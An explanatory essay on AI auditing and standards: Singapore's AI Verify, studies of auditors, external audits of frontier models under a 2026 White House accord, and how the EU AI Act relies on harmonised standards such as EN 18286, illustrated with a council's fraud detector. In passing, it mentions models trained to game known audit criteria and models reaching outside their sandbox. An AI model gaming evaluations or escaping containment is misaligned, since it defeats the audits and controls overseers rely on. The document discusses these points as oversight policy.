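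Singapore's AI Verify relies more on software. It combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness, organised under 11 principles. Companies can run it themselves and publish the report. It sets no passing marks, so readers have to interpret the results. Two companies that run the same test on the same data should get the same number, which isn't guaranteed with a catalogue based on argument. However, the tests cover only a few of the principles.

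### What researchers know about auditors

There is much more research on how to audit AI than on what auditors find. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on system integration audits, which examine how an AI system's parts work together. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and over half the documents didn't specify the auditor's role. More than ten roles took part, and more than two-thirds of the audits divided the evaluation among several parties.

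The review contrasts this with American aviation, where outside auditors must complete set training, and concludes that AI audits currently look more like evaluations. That seems right, but over 66% of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals. A proposal often has no auditor to name, so the figures probably understate how independent working auditors are.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), which cites an interview study of 35 auditors by Ojewale and colleagues, describes a lack of robust tools, metrics, standards and skills for AI auditing. It also describes the principles behind AI auditing as conflicting and hard to turn into working procedures. The product standards were supposed to provide the missing metrics.

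An audit's readers may need different information from what the auditor wrote down. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gave audit records to four practitioners who evaluate AI in e-commerce. In sessions of about an hour, they thought aloud while deciding which findings to pursue and what evidence they would need before acting. Asking readers what they need before designing a report is sensible, though four people from one industry can't represent the field.

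*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany evaluation results and reports interviews with stakeholders about it. The card would record who the auditors were, how they were selected, any conflicts of interest, why they chose their metrics, and how much time and computing power they had. The council could use such a card straight away, because a recall of 80% deserves less trust if the supplier chose the evaluator and allowed two days than if the council chose the evaluator and allowed a month.

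These studies don't observe certifiers during ISO/IEC 42001 audits or compare the products of certified and uncertified suppliers. That comparison seems to be missing for ISO/IEC 5338 too.

### Outside auditors for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models already let outsiders examine some of their work. AISI tests models before release, and METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. These evaluators designed their own tests or judged the developer's argument, rather than auditing against a product standard.

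*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should keep that freedom by defining their own metrics and criteria, not merely confirming the ones a company has picked. This conflicts with SQuaRE, in which the parties fix the measures beforehand. Fixed measures are better for payroll software, because it can't adapt to the test. But a developer that knows the exact criteria can train a model to meet them, and the proposal requires protection against this kind of gaming. The drawback of letting auditors define their own criteria is that two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same model.

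The proposal sets stricter conditions for auditor independence than ISO/IEC 42006. It would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait before switching. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

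Outside audits are about to become more common. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for six companies that had signed its AI accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each will also announce by then how it plans to introduce internal controls, which should monitor the alignment of models and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways.

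Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These terms meet few of the conditions for an auditable standard. The auditors will arrive a month before the criteria are due, and the companies will set the criteria themselves. "Model safety" doesn't define which models or versions the auditor should examine. The announced terms also don't specify what evidence the auditors should examine or what accreditation they need. If a company asks its new auditor to help write the standards in January, the auditor will later check its own advice, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids for certifiers.

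A limit on how often a model reaches outside its sandbox could become a requirement fairly quickly. Anthropic already measures this rate for its own models, using a weakened sandbox. A company could set a maximum rate and let the auditor choose the scenarios, which would give the auditor a number to check and some protection against a model that developers had trained on the test. Companies could agree on such a limit without waiting for an international standard.

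### Box-ticking, and what records are good for

Critics call management system audits box-ticking. The audits are open to that criticism because the supplier writes the procedure, fills in the forms, pays the auditor and receives the certificate. Once the supplier knows that auditors ask for a signed record of every label check, it will make sure the records are signed, but a signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the labels.

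The usual defence, and a good one, is that documents make later scrutiny possible even if the first auditor only glances at them. If a family later complains about a wrongful investigation, the council can trace the mistake only if the supplier recorded which version flagged the claim and which labels went into that version. ISO/IEC 42006 similarly requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system. METR could call Anthropic's risk report inadequate only because Anthropic had written down its reasoning.

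But the defence depends on whether someone outside the company can read the documents. Certification bodies may not share what they learn about a client with a third party without the client's written consent. The council therefore sees the certificate but not the audit report, which records the three releases without label checks. The council should make that consent, and a copy of every audit report, a condition of the contract.

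Besides reading records, auditors can repeat some of the work, such as investigating 50 of the labelled claims again. At 20 minutes a claim, that would take one person about two working days, in an audit that may last only six. The rules allow this, because their list of methods isn't exhaustive, but they don't require it. Because the system's quality depends so heavily on its labels, the council would probably learn more from two days spent rechecking old claims than from the same time spent on the supplier's AI policy.

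## How the EU AI Act uses standards

A council has to negotiate for access to its supplier's audit report, but in the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) also gives suppliers duties that don't depend on the contract. The Act doesn't apply to a British council, but suppose the supplier also wants to sell its fraud detector to a city council in Ireland. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. This almost certainly includes the detector, so the supplier (the "provider" in the Act) would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

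The requirements are general. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. The supplier knows that its detector has a recall of 80% and a precision of 29%, but it can't tell from Article 15 whether either figure is appropriate. Since 1985, EU legislators have put the essential requirements in product laws and left the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explains in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

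### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Only one standard has gone through the whole process for the AI Act so far. This is EN 18286, on quality management, and it took these steps:

1. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU wrote the requirement into law. Article 17 obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.
2. The Commission asked for a standard. It sent its first request on AI to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and replaced it in 2025, after the Act had become law.
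3. JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee on AI, drafted the text. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they can't vote.
4. The draft went out for public comment, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.
5. The Commission assessed the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
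6. The Commission published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard has had legal effect since 14 October 2026.

A provider that follows a standard cited in this way gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show with its own evidence that it meets the requirements.

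The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Each draft has an annex that relates its contents to the Act's requirements. If an Irish authority suspects that the detector treats a minority unfairly, the supplier can't answer by pointing to EN 18286, because that standard covers how the company manages quality. If Parliament or a member state formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference, limiting or ending the presumption.

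### Who assesses the detector

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment. The provider can sometimes do this itself, but otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to do these assessments.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits, hiring and education | The provider |
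| Biometric systems listed in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body |

The supplier of the fraud detector can therefore test it, sign a declaration and sell it without any outside review. The presumption of conformity would matter later, if a claimant complained and an authority investigated.

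Companies that sell face recognition won't be able to assess their own systems before sale if, when the duties begin, there are still no harmonised standards for the system itself and the Commission has issued no specifications. They will all need a notified body, and member states are also behind in setting up the arrangements for those bodies.

The Act also requires a provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The supplier may have made such a change when it retrained the detector after claims moved online. It could have avoided a new assessment by describing this kind of retraining in the first one.

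### One standard in force, the rest late

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was that standards were late, which the recitals state had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

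CEN and CENELEC had originally agreed to deliver by April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In early December 2026, this was the position:

| Subject | Article of the Act | Document | Status |
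|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft issued for comment in May 2026 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft issued for comment in May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Public comment ended in October 2026 |
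| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft issued for comment in May 2026 |

The trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, has five parts. Sources disagree about how the parts are numbered because the numbering has changed. One CEN/CENELEC listing still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" for part 2, but the summary below it describes transparency.

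The new dates leave little time. CEN/CENELEC expect to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027, a year after they sent the draft out for comment. If the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about three months to adapt before December. At the same pace, the drafts on accuracy and robustness would have had to go out for comment by early September 2026, a month after those projects began, just to be cited by December 2027. The committee may save time by reusing older text, but the standards on whether a detector works will probably be among the last to be published.

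The drafts also depend on one another. A provider can't decide which events to log until it has identified the hazards, so the logging draft refers to the risk management draft. JTC 21 has prepared a technical report on how the standards fit together, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

As a fallback, the Commission can use Article 41 to write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. In February 2026 it wasn't planning any, but said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

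EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024, the European edition of the quality model for AI, is not a harmonised standard under the Act. As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any standard for the Act, and CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard. The supplier can still organise its tests under the headings of 25059, but this doesn't oblige an authority to presume that the system complies with the Act.

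### Why Europe didn't simply adopt the ISO texts

ISO/IEC had already published or nearly finished several AI standards when the Commission sent its first request, and adopting them would have saved years. JTC 21 uses some international work; for example, its logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on the same subject. But JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC.

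The main reason is that the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO standards mostly address risks to an organisation or the quality of a product. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes this point in setting out what the new standards should look like.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags an honest family, which then falls behind with the rent but never complains. The supplier loses no money or customers, so a risk assessment based on its own objectives might record almost no risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, neither of which depends on whether the family complains. The logging draft takes its definition of harm from CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury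 to health.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, unsuitable for Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in how they understand risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, but they can still decide what to do about the results according to their own objectives.

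A supplier with a 42001 certificate therefore still has work to do for EN 18286. adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's request called for procedures on documents and resources, including security of supply, and for a list of who is responsible for what.

A product quality model has a different gap, because a supplier using ISO/IEC 25059 could report an accuracy of 97.8% without considering what happened to the 198 honest claimants whom the detector flagged. The vocabulary also differs. In SQuaRE, performance means speed and resource use, but in the Act, and so in the logging draft, it means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The logging draft also describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, which is closer to what a buyer would expect than the definition in the draft of 25059.

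### Do the drafts set thresholds?

Under the logging draft, the provider must determine how much traceability suits the system's purpose, then use a table to see which extra requirements apply. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must make sure that logs last long enough for somebody to identify the harm and trace its cause. The supplier of the fraud detector would have to ask whether a false alarm could make a family lose its home, and how long it might take to discover why.

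The draft's examples of changes that can be logged include the accuracy of predictions and the quality of data, so the fall in precision from 29% to 18% after claims moved online would be a natural event to record. The draft doesn't specify how large a fall is acceptable.

Part 4 is unlikely to set a numerical threshold for accuracy, because CEN/CENELEC intend it for every sector. No single recall figure could suit both a benefit fraud detector and a system that screens job applicants. The Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use, so the Irish council should at least learn the recall, but it would still have to decide whether that recall is good enough.

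Robustness has the same problem because, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues, the changes a system must withstand depend on its use, data and model. According to the paper, the Commission's request recognised the need for a range of technical options, but the planned standards don't yet offer that much detail. The paper proposes several layers of standards, so that general rules can lead to tests for particular contexts. This seems sensible, but the committee has struggled to finish one layer and won't reach the others soon.

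The Commission wants more precision than the drafts have had. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, its checklist for assessing standards includes these criteria:

- The text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and can demonstrate compliance objectively.
- The requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company.

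In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts and found that one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The criteria resemble what the first council wanted from its two consultants. ISO/IEC 25059 does well on the third criterion, but it leaves evaluators too many choices to meet the first. EN 18286 does well on the first but poorly on the third, because most requirements in a standard on Article 17 must concern the company. It is the only cited standard, and it can do little for a buyer who wants evidence about the product.

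A standard can meet the first criterion without setting a universal threshold if it specifies how the provider must choose one. It could require the provider to report recall with its uncertainty interval, name the groups it tested, and justify its threshold by the harm that errors cause. Two providers with recalls of 80% and 60% could then both follow the standard, but an authority could compare their reasons.

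Datasets and bias need similar judgements. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative", and the council's sample of ten claims showed how much a representativeness score depends on who lists the groups. The bias standard will have to specify whether to compare figures such as the detector's two false alarm rates, 1.36% and 4.55%, by dividing or subtracting them.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 at least makes it easier to obtain such figures. Originally, only providers of high-risk systems could use the Act's legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that basis to organisations that use those systems, provided the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The Irish council could therefore check the detector on its own claimants without having to rely on the supplier's test.

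### Private committees and public values

Deciding how much more often a detector may wrongly flag people in one group than in another is only partly a technical matter. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argues that EU policymakers appear to rely on standards for detailed guidance on fundamental rights, but standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. The European Commission (2025) accepted that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

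Some critics object to the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, 55% in all, while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four people each. The Commission cites a later survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

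Both figures could be right. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, only the 54 company representatives would count as industry, and the others would make up 62%. Outsiders cannot check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics.

Companies have to be involved because they know how AI systems work and will have to apply the standards. The EU also pays consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standardisation. On average, the trade union confederation ETUC receives €366,000 a year and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, though this covers all their standards work, not only AI. The small drafting group set up in October 2025 makes membership more important, because fewer people now write the text.

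In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission refused most of the requests in February 2026. It had earlier said that it wasn't responsible for the content of standards, but in its reply it stressed its duty to monitor the process and assess the results. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this doesn't apply to drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

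The Commission also rejected using the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI. That is a good reason not to exclude people, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret. On disclosure, it said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to do what it could to make these bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later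 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission made its February arguments before she issued these suggestions.

More transparency would show who made the value judgements, but somebody would still have to make them. If the bias standard sets a maximum ratio between two groups' false alarm rates, a private committee will have chosen it. Otherwise the company providing the system will choose it, and the presumption of conformity could make that choice harder for an authority to challenge. The drafts seem to be heading towards leaving the ratio to providers, which critics of the committee should like even less. The Irish council can avoid some of this problem by writing its own maximum into the contract, since the Act doesn't stop buyers from setting stricter requirements.
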